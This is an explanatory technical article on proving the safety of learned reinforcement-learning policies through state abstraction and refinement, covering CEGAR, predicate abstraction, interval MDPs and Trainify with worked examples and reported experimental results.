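# Refining state abstractions to verify the safety of learned policies

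## What does it mean to verify a policy on an abstraction?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called an agent tries actions in an environment, usually a simulated one, receives rewards, and adjusts itself to collect more of them. Training produces a policy, which is a function that takes what the agent observes and returns an action or a probability for each possible action. Today, policies are mostly neural networks. Verifying a policy means proving mathematically that it never brings the agent into a dangerous state, or does so only with a small, known probability.

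A car, a drone or a pole balanced on a cart can be in infinitely many states, so no computer can check them one at a time. Verifiers instead group the states into a finite number of abstract states, or cells, and check those. If the cells are too coarse, the check fails even for a safe policy, and the verifier has to split some of them and try again, which is called refinement. Every split adds work, so the amount of computation depends heavily on which cells the verifier splits.

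Testing does not solve the problem, because a test covers only some of the possible runs and, as Cousot points out in *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell*, the failures may be among the others. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) illustrate how much tests can miss. They studied a version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in which 45 neural networks issue the turn commands. The networks compress a large table of precomputed decisions, but verifying them is the same kind of problem as verifying a policy learned by trial and error. Bak and Tran simulated a hundred batches of 1.5 million encounters. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 near-collisions on average. With the aircraft closing vertically, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. A systematic search found collisions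 in the vertical case too, including one with the system's own aircraft flying at 964 feet per second. The highest speed in any such case in the simulations was 343 feet per second.

High reward does not prove that a policy is safe either. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) trained decision-tree policies to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, a task whose reward fully covers the safety constraint. Yet they could not verify any of the policies with near-maximal reward for the full 200 steps, and they could verify one of them for only 27. The verifier may be partly responsible, since failing to prove a policy safe does not show that it is unsafe.

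### The closed loop and its two safety questions

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) defines the terms needed to state the problem. A state s is a list of numbers, such as a distance and a speed. At each time step, the policy π maps the state to an action a, or to a probability for each action in a finite set. The environment step E then produces the next state, s′ = E(s, a). Together, the policy and environment form the closed loop. A verification problem also specifies the start states, the unsafe states, and a time horizon k, the number of steps the proof has to cover. The policy here reads the state directly. Agents that act on camera images are harder to verify.

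One can then ask whether failure is possible at all. For a policy that always picks the same action in the same state, König and colleagues answer this with reachable sets. Let S₀ be the set of start states. The set reachable after one more step is

Sᵢ₊₁ = { E(s, π(s)) : s in Sᵢ }.

If none of the sets from S₀ up to the horizon contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe for that long.

One can also check whether the probability of failure stays below a threshold, which Bacci and Parker write as p_safe. The probability of failing within k steps follows from a recursion. It is 1 if the current state is unsafe, and 0 if the state is safe and no steps remain. Otherwise, it is the average of the possible next states' failure probabilities with k − 1 steps to go, weighted by how likely the policy is to move to each. The threshold must hold from every start state, not just on average across them.

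For many neural policies, only the probability question is very useful. A network that ends in a softmax, the usual function for turning raw scores into probabilities, gives every action a probability above zero. Such a policy can therefore fail if any sequence of actions leads to failure, and in most interesting tasks at least one does.

Both questions are asked over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, and a proof for k steps doesn't cover anything after step k. The horizon can be short. With a limit of three hours per run, Bacci and Parker mostly reached between 6 and 20 steps. König and colleagues reached 200 on a task in which a car has to swing its way out of a valley, but they used deterministic decision trees, which are much easier to analyse than neural networks that choose actions probabilistically.

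### One decision or a whole trajectory

Much of the work on verifying neural networks concerns a single decision. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot that measures distances by laser and can go forward, left or right. The robot should not choose to go forward when an obstacle is straight ahead. Using only the network, the verifier checks that for all sensor readings within some noise margin of that situation, the network's score for "forward" stays below the higher of its scores for left and right.

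To check trajectories, the verifier needs a model of the environment and has to show that no run of the closed loop from any start state ends in a collision. Marzari and colleagues describe the tools for checking single decisions as the most mature, and say the main difficulty for the others is the amount of computation needed to follow trajectories. But a policy can pass the single-decision check at every step and still cause a collision. For example, a robot that turns left at one step and right at the next passes both times, but if each turn carries it a little forward, it may still hit the obstacle.

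A standard property that researchers check on the ACAS Xu networks is that the system commands a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. This property doesn't cover how the aircraft responds to the turn or what the system commands a second later. Bak and Tran analysed the closed loop and found near mid-air collisions, even when they assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to commands and an intruder flying in a straight line. In one of these collisions, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path.

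### Cells, over-approximation and false alarms

As an example, a car drives towards an obstacle and brakes as hard as it can, at 5 m/s². At speed v, it needs v²/10 metres to stop. The state is the car's distance to the obstacle and its speed. The car fails if it hits the obstacle, but stopping right at it counts as safe.

An abstraction replaces single states with cells, here rectangles of distance and speed, and the environment step with an abstract step between cells. For this replacement to be valid, Bacci and Parker require that, for every state s in a cell and every action a, the abstract step leads to a set containing E(s, a). A cell counts as unsafe if any state in it is unsafe. The resulting model is an over-approximation, because it allows everything the real system can do and possibly more.

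Verification on the abstraction is sound, meaning that if no abstract path reaches an unsafe cell, no real run reaches an unsafe state. The first state of any real run lies in a start cell, and each later state lies in a cell that the abstract step allows from the previous cell. Every real run therefore has a corresponding path in the abstraction, and if the run reaches an unsafe state, that path reaches an unsafe cell.

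A crash in the abstraction does not imply that the real car can crash. Suppose the car starts 30 m from the obstacle at 14 m/s. It needs 19.6 m to stop, so it is safe. After one second of braking it has covered 11.5 m, so it is 18.5 m away and moving at 9 m/s. Now suppose one cell holds all distances from 10 to 20 m and all speeds from 5 to 15 m/s. The car is in that cell, but so is a car 11 m away at 14 m/s, which will crash. The abstraction does not distinguish the two cars, so it contains a path from the start, through the cell, to a crash. The real car never follows this path, because it stops with 10.4 m to spare. Such a path is called a spurious counterexample, and the resulting alarm is a false alarm.

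Here the extra behaviour comes from switching between trajectories inside a cell, and it can also come from the shapes the verifier uses to enclose sets of states. König and colleagues tried boxes, which fit the straight-edged regions of a decision tree exactly but lose track of how position and speed vary together. They also tried zonotopes, a kind of symmetric polytope, which preserve those links when the dynamics are linear but don't fit the tree's regions exactly. They note that with either shape, a "safe" verdict is a proof, but an "unsafe" verdict may be wrong.

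### Abstraction with probabilities

Arrows between cells are not enough to answer the probability question, because the policy may brake with probability 0.7 in one corner of a cell and 0.9 in another. Bacci and Parker therefore use an interval Markov decision process (IMDP), a finite model that moves from cell to cell at random, with each probability given only as a range. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys the wider family of models in which the probabilities are known only to lie in some set. To get the ranges for a neural network, Bacci and Parker encode the network as linear constraints with on/off variables for its neurons. An optimiser then finds the largest and smallest scores that each action can receive anywhere in the cell, and they use these scores to compute bounds on the probabilities.

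The verifier solves the model by assuming the worst within the ranges. Say the policy brakes with probability between 0.7 and 0.9 and otherwise coasts, and say the probability of a later crash is 0.01 after braking and 0.20 after coasting. The worst case puts as much weight on coasting as the range allows:

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.067.

The most favourable case is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.029. With a threshold of 0.05, the cell is undecided. If the verifier separates the states where the policy brakes with probability 0.8 or more, their worst case is 0.048, below the threshold. The rest of the cell remains undecided.

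Bacci and Parker prove that the worst-case value computed in this way is an upper bound on the true failure probability of every state in the cell. As before, a bound below the threshold proves safety, but a higher one is inconclusive, because the policy may be unsafe or the grouping may have inflated the bound.

### Abstract, check, stop or refine

All the methods follow the same loop. The verifier builds an abstraction and checks whether the policy is safe on it. If the check succeeds, the policy is proved safe. If it fails, the verifier can replay the suspicious path on the real system, and if the path ends in failure there too, the policy is unsafe. Otherwise, the verifier refines the abstraction and checks again.

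The methods differ in how they refine the abstraction. In the car example, the earlier cell, with distances from 10 to 20 m and speeds from 5 to 15 m/s, contains both safe and unsafe states. The verifier can halve it by speed or by distance.

| Cut | Piece | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Metres needed to stop | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at speed 10 | slow half | 10–20 | 5–10 | 2.5–10 | safe |
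| at speed 10 | fast half | 10–20 | 10–15 | 10–22.5 | undecided |
| at distance 15 | near half | 10–15 | 5–15 | 2.5–22.5 | undecided |
| at distance 15 | far half | 15–20 | 5–15 | 2.5–22.5 | undecided |

Cutting the cell at a speed of 10 m/s proves the slow half safe. It also removes the false alarm, because the car that arrives at 9 m/s now lands in that half. Cutting at a distance of 15 m settles neither half, and more cuts by distance would not help. Even a very thin slice would contain both cars at 15 m/s, which crash because they need 22.5 m to stop, and cars at 5 m/s, which stop in time, so a verifier that cut only by distance would never finish.

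The good cut also leaves some cells unsettled. The true border between stopping and crashing is the curve where the distance equals v²/10, and any rectangle that straddles it, however small, contains both states that stop and states that crash. About 28% of the original cell is unsafe, and refinement can't change that. The aim is therefore to settle the cells that the closed loop can reach from its start states and leave the rest coarse.

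Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) uses the false alarm to choose the cut. Other rules use the probability spread, which is how much the policy's action probabilities vary within a cell, or how uncertain the outcome from the cell still is.

Bak and Tran ran the loop on a large scale to analyze ACAS Xu. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks, then worked backwards from all possible collisions to see whether any legitimate starting position led there. The first grid, with steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, gave 1,267,200 pieces to check. When the search found a path, they replayed its starting point on the original system without rounding. If the original avoided the collision, they halved the grid steps in turn and searched again. On the full range of conditions, the search usually took less than a minute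 to find a collision that also occurred in the replay. When they restricted the system's own aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and no unsafe path remained.

That last result holds for an aircraft that flies with the rounding built in, but Bak and Tran say it does not carry over to the original networks. This is because rounding changes what the controller does, whereas an over-approximation would have to allow everything the original controller does.

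Refinement does not always tighten the bounds on a system's behaviour. Gracia and Lahijanian (2026), in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*, study a version of the loop for designing controllers under random disturbances. It computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability of success and refines until the two are close enough. They warn that finer cells can leave the bounds no tighter or even loosen them. The loop is certain to finish if the range of probabilities that the model allows narrows to nothing as the cells shrink. IMDPs built in the common way, from the set of states reachable in one step, lack that guarantee. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025), by the same researchers, gives part of the reason. An IMDP bounds the probability of each cell separately, so it may not capture that two neighbouring cells together must receive, say, a fifth of the total. It then allows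 behaviour that the real system cannot show. The missing guarantee concerns one way of building IMDPs and does not mean that refinement fails in practice.

### What splitting cannot remove

A verifier's bounds can be loose, or its verdict open, for three different reasons, and splitting cells helps with only one of them.

First, the abstraction can be too coarse. A single cell may contain both safe and unsafe states, or states where the policy brakes with probability 0.7 along with states where it brakes with probability 0.9. Splitting the cell separates them.

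The policy itself can also be random. If it brakes with probability 0.8 in one exact state and otherwise coasts, a cell containing only that state would still have a braking probability of 0.8. Refinement can narrow a range of 0.7 to 0.9 down to 0.8, but only a different policy could make braking certain. Refinement also cannot remove randomness in the environment, such as gusts of wind, which Bacci and Parker leave out of their model.

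Finally, the verifier may not know how the environment works. This ignorance is usually called epistemic uncertainty, while randomness is called aleatoric uncertainty (Badings, 2023, *Decision-making under uncertainty*). Marzari and colleagues observe that most verification methods avoid epistemic uncertainty by assuming a known environment. *DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that designs a policy and bounds its chance of success without this assumption. The tool uses only transitions sampled from a simulator and a limit on how much nearby states can drift apart in one step. From these samples, it computes ranges for the transition probabilities of an IMDP, and the final bound holds with 99.9% confidence.

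One of their experiments isolates the effect of limited data. The task was to drive an underpowered car up a hill, and the abstraction had 250,501 states throughout, with no further splitting. With 1,000 samples for each pair of cell and action, the tool could guarantee only a 0.055 probability of success. The guarantee rose to 0.770 with 10,000 samples and to 0.974 with 100,000. At each sample size, the car reached the top in all 1,000 simulated runs.

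In such a model, a range can be wide because data are scarce or because the cells are coarse, and these causes are hard to tell apart. A rule that splits cells wherever the ranges are widest may therefore split cells where the real problem is missing data. If the data set is fixed, each half of a split cell also keeps only part of the samples, so the share of the uncertainty due to limited data grows.

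## How does a false counterexample show where to refine?

Edmund Clarke, Orna Grumberg and colleagues introduced counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) in 2000 for model checking, in which a program explores every state of a finite model of a circuit or piece of software to check whether a property holds. Such models are often too large to explore, and the main difficulty was constructing a smaller abstract model that was still precise enough. Chadha and Viswanathan (2008) describe how CEGAR automates this construction by starting from a coarse abstraction and using each false counterexample to refine it, in *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*.

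As with the braking car, a counterexample is false when a run from the start enters some cell in one state, but the counterexample's next step is possible only from another state in that cell. The verifier follows the counterexample from the start until it reaches this cell, then splits the cell to separate the two states.

Some verifiers of single networks use the same idea. For example, *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses it to choose splits inside the network. In a series of papers since 2022, a group at Saarland University has developed the method for whole runs of a neural policy.

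### Predicates and solver queries

Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, study policies that choose from a finite set of actions, in environments whose state variables are bounded integers. They define cells using predicates, which are linear constraints on the state variables, such as x = 7 or x ≤ y. Two states are in the same cell if each predicate is either true in both or false in both, so n predicates give at most 2ⁿ cells. Refining the abstraction means adding a predicate. The researchers call the method policy predicate abstraction because the abstraction covers only the transitions the policy takes, not all those the environment allows.

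For example, a robot stands x metres from the top of a staircase, where x is a whole number no larger than 7. It can roll 3 m forward or stop, and it falls if x drops to 0 or below. The policy rolls the robot forward at 5, 6 and 7 m and stops it at 3 and 4 m. It also rolls the robot forward at 1 and 2 m, because it was never trained that close to the stairs. The robot starts at 6 or 7 m, so it rolls once, stops at 3 or 4 m and never falls.

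With the single predicate x ≤ 0, there are two cells, one for a fallen robot and one for 1 to 7 m. The verifier has to find out whether the abstraction contains a step from the second cell to the first. It uses an SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of constraints or proves that none exist. Here the solver looks for an x with

1 ≤ x ≤ 7, x − 3 ≤ 0, and score_forward(x) > score_stop(x).

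The first constraint describes the cell, the second the fall, and the third the policy's choice. The value x = 2 satisfies all three, so the abstraction contains the step. Such a solution is called a witness for the step.

The constraint on the policy's choice is the hardest to check because it brings the whole network into the query. Each hidden neuron outputs max(z, 0), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, so the solver has to consider two cases for every neuron. A network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each has 128 such neurons. Z3, a general-purpose solver, could rarely handle queries like this. Vinzent and colleagues therefore let the integer variables take any real value at first so that they can use Marabou, a solver built for neural networks. If no real solution exists, no integer solution exists either, and the verifier can rule out the step. If Marabou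 returns a fraction such as x = 1.4, the verifier tries again with x ≤ 1 and with x ≥ 2, and continues splitting in this way until it finds an integer solution or shows that none exists.

Each query covers a single decision, so it contains only one copy of the network. Bounded model checking, an alternative, puts an entire run into one query, with a copy of the network for every step. In the 2022 experiments, it got no further than seven steps in 12 hours on the block-stacking, sliding-tile and transport problems.

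In those experiments, the researchers still chose the predicates by hand, and verification was usually fastest with a medium number of them. Many predicates produced too many cells, while with few predicates each query covered a large region of the network's inputs and took much longer to solve. A coarse abstraction of a neural policy can also be slow to verify, which is a problem for CEGAR because it starts with a coarse abstraction.

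### When the environment or the policy breaks the path

Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, automated the choice of predicates. When the verifier finds an abstract path to an unsafe cell, it first ignores the policy and checks whether the path's sequence of actions could lead from any start state to an unsafe state. If it could not, the environment alone rules out the path. The verifier then works backwards from the condition that failed, computing the weakest precondition at each earlier step. This is exactly what must be true before an action for the condition to be true after it. For example, for the robot to be at x ≤ 0 after rolling 3 m, it must be at x ≤ 3 before. The verifier adds these conditions as predicates so that the abstraction can track them along the path.

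If the environment allows the path, the verifier takes one concrete run that follows it and evaluates the policy network at each state. If the policy chooses the path's action every time, the run is a real failure, so the policy is unsafe. Otherwise, the verifier finds the first state where the policy chooses a different action. That state shares a cell with the witness, a state in which the policy chooses the path's action. Witness splitting adds predicates that separate the two states, one for each variable in which they differ, and places each cut right next to the witness. It also adds the weakest preconditions of these predicates.

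The robot example takes three refinements:

| Round | Cells (metres from the stairs) | Abstract path to a fall | What breaks it | New predicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fallen; 1–7 | 1–7 → fallen | Environment: one roll from 6 or 7 m ends at 3 or 4 m | x ≤ 3 |
| 2 | fallen; 1–3; 4–7 | 4–7 → 1–3 → fallen | Policy: the run 6 → 3 → 0 is possible, but the policy stops at 3 m (witness: 2 m) | x > 2, x > 5 |
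| 3 | fallen; 1–2; 3; 4–5; 6–7 | 6–7 → 4–5 → 1–2 → fallen | Policy: the run 7 → 4 → 1 → −2 is possible, but the policy stops at 4 m (witness: 5 m) | x < 5 |
| 4 | fallen; 1–2; 3; 4; 5; 6–7 | none | – | – |

In round 4, the only steps from the start cell lead to 3 m and 4 m, where the policy stops, so the policy is safe. The positions 1 m and 2 m still share a cell. The policy would fail from both, but the robot never reaches them, so the verifier does not need to split that cell. Round 3 also shows that one split may not be enough. The second refinement removed the false path through 3 m, but the verifier then found a similar one through the neighbouring cell.

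In *Neural Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent and Hoffmann avoid adding "the policy rolls forward here" as a predicate, although that is the distinction that matters. They explain that every such predicate would put another copy of the network into later queries, which would quickly become too hard to solve. Cuts on single variables keep the queries small, though they only approximate the boundary between the policy's actions.

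The verifier evaluates the policy on only one concrete run per path, because an exact check would need a query with a copy of the network for every step. It can therefore miss a real failure, since the policy might follow the same path from another start state. The verifier then refines the abstraction unnecessarily and finds the failure in a later round. Vinzent and colleagues prove that every refinement separates at least two states that shared a cell. Because there are finitely many states, the loop must end with either a proof of safety or a real failure.

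The researchers tested the method on 27 problems, with a limit of 12 hours each. It proved 14 policies safe and 6 unsafe, and ran out of time on the other 7. They also gave the problems to nuXmv, a general-purpose verifier, with the network written out as constraints. nuXmv was faster on three of the six unsafe policies but proved none safe. This is a large advantage for the specialised method, although the problems are small by machine-learning standards. For a four-block problem and a network with 16 neurons per layer, the loop used 10 rounds and 19 predicates, and took 9 seconds. For a sliding puzzle with eight tiles and a network with 32 neurons per layer, it used 72 rounds and 123 predicates, and took 11 hours. The researchers put the practical limit at around 80 predicates, with some exceptions.

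In most of these runs, the path failed more often because of the environment than because of the policy. In the sliding puzzle just mentioned, the policy caused a split in only 14 of the 72 rounds, so much of the work went into building a reasonable model of the environment. The transport problems were different, and in one of them the policy caused a split in 20 of 22 rounds.

### Choosing the cut

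A false counterexample identifies a cell and two states to separate, but usually there are many ways to separate them. If the states differ in ten variables, a cut on any one of those variables can separate them. The two states may also lie far apart, with the policy's decision boundary anywhere between them.

The 2023 experiments compared witness splitting with a cruder rule that separates the state where the policy disagreed from every other state. The cruder rule was faster on 11 problems, mostly easy ones, but witness splitting solved three more. *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, 2023) then tried to choose the variables more carefully. Its method starts from the witness and uses a solver to find variables that can move part of the way towards the other state without changing the policy's action. It treats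 these variables as irrelevant and splits only on the rest.

For a policy that stacks eight blocks, this reduced the average number of predicates from policy-related splits from 27 to 11, as intended. However, the number of rounds rose from 36 to 52, and the total number of predicates stayed at 62 because the verifier had to add more predicates through other refinements. Across the benchmarks, no rule was consistently best. On 9 of the 16 problems that at least one version solved, even choosing variables and cut points at random gave running times of the same order of magnitude as the best rule.

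The researchers suspect that their problems are too small to show the differences. Chance also plays a large part because the solver may return any of several witnesses. A single rule's running times often varied by as much as their average. Still, the result suggests that most of the benefit comes from finding the right cell, and there is little evidence so far that choosing carefully where to cut it helps much.

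The order in which the verifier finds counterexamples seems to matter more. In the 2023 experiments, the search prioritized cells that matched the unsafe condition on the most predicates, and it stopped at the first unsafe path. Without this priority, the verifier solved seven fewer problems.

### Counterexamples with probabilities

So far, a single path to an unsafe state has been enough to show that a policy is unsafe, but it may not be enough to show that the probability of failure reaches a threshold. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method to check whether that probability stays below the threshold over an unlimited number of steps. The policy still picks one action in each state, but the action's outcome may be random. Where the model leaves open which of several things will happen, the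 verifier assumes the worst. Bacci and Parker instead covered random policies in deterministic environments over a fixed number of steps.

Suppose the threshold is 0.05. Two paths to failure with probabilities of 0.03 and 0.04 do not violate it individually, but their total probability of 0.07 does. A counterexample is now a set of paths whose total probability exceeds the threshold, together with the worst-case choices that lead to them.

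Chadha and Viswanathan examined three proposed forms for such counterexamples, including sets of paths, and showed that for each form, a system can violate some properties without having a counterexample of that form. They used small Markov decision processes as counterexamples instead. Finding the smallest one is NP-complete, so there is probably no efficient way to do it in general, but it is easy to find one from which nothing more can be removed. Their result concerns a broad class of properties, and sets of paths are still sufficient for a simple limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Whenever that probability exceeds the limit, some finite set of paths to unsafe states has a combined probability that also exceeds it.

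The paths in the set must also be possible from the same starting position. Suppose the floor is slippery, and the robot can fall along one path from 6 m, with probability 0.03, and along a different path from 7 m, with probability 0.04. The abstraction puts 6 m and 7 m in a single start cell, so it includes both paths and adds their probabilities to get a failure probability of 0.07. The counterexample is false, even though both paths are real, because a real robot starts at only one of these positions and its risk is at most 0.04.

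The verifier has to split the start cell here. Each path is possible from some start state, so a split along either path would not help. Vinzent and colleagues' rule, start witness splitting, collects start states from which the different paths are possible and adds cuts between their values, in this case x ≤ 6. The two paths then begin in different cells, so the abstraction no longer adds up their probabilities.

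### The probabilistic algorithm

A set of paths can be false because of a single path or because of the combination, and in each case either the environment or the policy may be responsible. The algorithm checks for all four causes:

1. It begins with the unsafe condition as its only predicate. It computes the highest failure probability in the abstraction, over all start cells and all worst-case choices. If this is no higher than the threshold, the policy is safe.
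2. Otherwise, it collects abstract paths to failure, starting with the most probable. It checks each path against the environment, ignoring the policy. If the environment breaks a path, it refines with weakest preconditions and returns to step 1.
3. Once the paths add up to more than the threshold, it computes the highest total that they can reach from one common start state, still ignoring the policy. If the total is too low, it collects more paths. If the remaining paths could not make up the difference, it splits the start cell and returns to step 1.
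4. It now brings in the network. It takes the paths that gave the highest total and checks whether the policy allows each of them. If the policy breaks one, it uses witness splitting and returns to step 1.
5. Finally, it checks whether the policy allows all of these paths from one common start state. If so, the policy is unsafe. If not, it splits the start cell and returns to step 1.

Queries that include the network are much slower, so the algorithm leaves the network until last and step 5 tests only one set of paths. Another set might have passed, so the algorithm can reject a real counterexample. This leads to an unnecessary refinement, as in the earlier method, but never to a wrong verdict. A "safe" verdict is a proof because the abstraction is an over-approximation. An "unsafe" verdict is correct because the algorithm has found real paths that share a start state and together exceed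 the threshold.

The algorithm uses a probability cutoff, set to 0.00001 in the experiments, to guarantee that each round ends. If the abstraction contains a loop, a single counterexample can have infinitely many paths, each less probable than the last. The algorithm therefore stops collecting paths once their total probability exceeds the threshold and at least one path is below the cutoff. It then refines the abstraction if it cannot confirm the counterexample.

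Refinement ends after a finite number of rounds because there are finitely many states and each round separates at least two that shared a cell. In the worst case, it continues until every cell contains one state, when the abstraction matches the real system and produces no more false counterexamples. This argument does not apply to continuous state spaces, where cells can be split forever. It also gives no useful limit on the running time, since the problems in the experiments have far too many states to list.

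A second version of the algorithm needs no fixed threshold. The abstraction gives an upper bound on the failure probability, and any set of paths that passes every check gives a lower bound. The algorithm moves the threshold up or down in steps of 0.05 and stops when the bounds are no more than 0.05 apart. It keeps its predicates when the threshold changes, so it often takes about as long as checking one threshold.

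### Results on planning problems

Vinzent and colleagues tested the second version on three kinds of planning problem:

- In Blocksworld, the policy moves blocks between stacks. Blocks sometimes drop onto the table, and too many blocks on the table is unsafe.
- In Puzzle, which has eight sliding tiles, a tile may move to an unsafe position by chance.
- In Transport, a truck that has loaded more than one package may drop one, which is unsafe.

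The policies were networks with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each, and each run had 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. The algorithm finished on 16 of the 32 instances.

In 10 of those 16, it found that the policy fails with a probability of at least 0.95. In the other six, the failure probability lay between 0.17 and 0.41. The lowest upper bound in any run was 0.19, for a policy that stacks four blocks, and that run took about two hours. The experiments show that the method can determine a failure probability, but it did not prove any policy almost always safe. This may be due more to the test problems than to the method, since the researchers deliberately added dangerous random events.

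The unfinished runs had difficulty at different steps. In five of them, the algorithm spent almost all its time analysing counterexamples. On eight instances, six of them unfinished, it had to collect more than 10,000 paths because the abstraction contained many improbable ways to fail and few probable ones. This was especially common for policies with a filter that restricts them to actions possible in the current state. The filter makes training easier but complicates verification. In nine other unfinished runs, counterexample analysis took 4% of the time or less, so the difficulty was in building and searching the abstraction. These nine runs include three of the four Transport instances and most of the Puzzle ones.

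For a fixed set of predicates, building the abstraction with probabilities took only slightly longer than in the older method, because each action has only a few possible outcomes. Better ways of handling large sets of paths, such as the compact representations the researchers suggest, might therefore help with the first group of unfinished runs, but they would not help with the second.

The researchers also tried five general probabilistic model checkers, Storm, PRISM, Modest, ePMC and PET. These ran out of time or memory on every instance except a six-block problem, which Storm solved in 180 seconds and the new algorithm solved in less than 80. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because these tools have no built-in support for neural networks and the researchers had to encode each network as part of the environment. Still, it shows that existing model checkers don't easily solve the problem.

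### Trainify and training on abstract states

The Saarland group takes a finished policy and looks for an abstraction that fits it. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had tried the reverse in *Learning on Abstract Domains*, choosing the abstraction first and training a policy to fit it. They divided the state space into a fixed grid of boxes and gave the network the lower and upper limits of the box containing the state, instead of the exact state. Every state in a box therefore produces the same action.

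This makes verification much easier. The verifier runs the network once per box to get the action, then uses only the environment's equations to work out which states the system can reach from that box, so it never has to analyze the inside of the network. The drawback is that someone has to choose the box size. Smaller boxes allow a better policy but produce more abstract states to check.

*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) uses CEGAR to choose the box size automatically. The tool trains a policy on coarse boxes and checks it. If the policy violates a property in some box, the tool splits that box, continues training on the finer grid and checks again. Besides safety, it can check goals, such as whether a car in a valley eventually reaches the top of the hill.

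Unlike the original CEGAR, Trainify does not check whether a counterexample is real. Jin and colleagues explain that checking would require knowing which start state led to the counterexample, which the abstraction hides. So Trainify splits the box in either case. This is less wasteful than it would be for a finished policy, because smaller boxes also give the policy more freedom to improve, but the extra splits add rounds of training and verification.

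Trainify splits a box only along variables that appear in the property, because halving it along all n variables would produce 2ⁿ pieces. If the property concerns the car's position, a box with positions from 0 to 0.2 becomes two boxes, from 0 to 0.1 and from 0.1 to 0.2, and the range of speeds stays the same. This rule can miss the variable that matters. In the earlier example of the braking car, the property concerns only the distance to the obstacle, but the useful split was by speed. Trainify would keep splitting by distance without success, unless the first grid was already fine enough in speed.

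Jin and colleagues tested Trainify on six standard control tasks, with 16 combinations of task, network and property. It produced a verified policy for all 16, and the rewards were about the same as with ordinary training. They also trained ordinary policies and checked them with Verisig 2.0, a tool that computes reachable sets. It verified 8 of the 16, was inconclusive on 2, and did not support the property in the other 6. Simulations found real violations in both inconclusive cases, so the comparison reflects differences between the policies as well as between the verifiers.

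Trainify's clearest advantage was that larger networks hardly slowed it down. On the task of driving the car uphill, checking the policy took 27 seconds per round with 16 neurons per layer and 29 seconds with 200. Verisig 2.0 needed 46 seconds for the smaller network and more than an hour for the larger one, though it was faster than Trainify on one of the simpler tasks. Trainify's guarantees also depend on a numerical optimiser, which computes how far each variable can move in one step. When the equations are nonlinear, such optimisers do not always find the true maximum, and if one misses it, the abstraction may leave out something the real system can do.

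Training on abstract states produces a new policy, so it does not help verify an existing one. Jin and colleagues also left two problems open. Simple boxes may not be practical for systems with many state variables, and their method did not cover policies that choose actions at random. By 2025, researchers had extended training on abstract states to such policies, which adds the difficulty of bounding the network's action probabilities over a whole cell.

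## How does splitting by the policy's uncertainty work?

A verifier can also split cells before it has found any counterexample, based only on what the policy does inside them. Bacci and Parker first did this in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) for deterministic policies, which always pick the same action in the same state. The randomness came from hardware faults, which the experiments modelled by giving each action a 0.2 probability of running twice, as if a control had stuck.

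To build the abstraction, the verifier must determine which action the policy takes in each cell. It adds a layer to the network whose output is negative if the policy chooses a particular action and positive if it does not. It then quickly computes upper and lower bounds on this output over the whole cell. If both bounds are negative, the policy takes the action everywhere in the cell, and if both are positive, it never takes the action there. Otherwise, the verifier halves the cell and repeats the check on each half, until each piece has a single action or is too small to split further.

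This does not work for softmax policies, because no piece, however small, has a single action. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies* (2022), Bacci and Parker instead split each cell until the action probabilities are nearly the same throughout each piece. If U(c, a) and L(c, a) are upper and lower bounds on the probability of action a in cell c, the probability spread is

spread(c) = the largest value of U(c, a) − L(c, a) over all actions a.

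The verifier splits a cell until the spread is at most a threshold, φ. The rule for deterministic policies is a special case, because their action probabilities are all 0 or 1. The true spread is then 1 if the policy uses more than one action in the cell and 0 if it uses only one.

The verifier splits cells while it builds the abstraction. It splits the start cells, works out where each action leads from each piece, splits the cells those actions reach, and repeats this until the horizon. It computes a failure probability only after that. CEGAR alternates between checking and refining, but here a user who finds the final bound too high has to choose a smaller φ and build the model again.

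### Bounding the action probabilities

The last layer of the network gives each action a score. To find the highest and lowest scores in a cell, the verifier describes the network with linear constraints. Each hidden neuron outputs y = max(z, 0), which is not linear, but a switch variable t that can only be 0 or 1 solves the problem. If M is a number larger than any value the neuron can reach, the constraints are

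y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ z + M·t, y ≤ M·(1 − t).

When t = 0, the constraints force y to equal z, and when t = 1, they force y to be 0. Problems that mix ordinary variables with switches like t are called mixed-integer linear programs. The verifier solves two of them for each action, one for the maximum score and one for the minimum, so a policy with three actions requires solving six programs per cell.

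The optimiser cannot maximise the probabilities directly, because softmax is not linear either. The verifier has to derive them from the scores. Softmax gives action j the probability

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(zᵢ − zⱼ)),

where the second sum covers all actions other than j. The second form shows that pⱼ rises with the action's own score and falls when any other score rises. Its upper bound therefore comes from taking the action's own score at its maximum, uⱼ, and all the others at their minimum, lᵢ:

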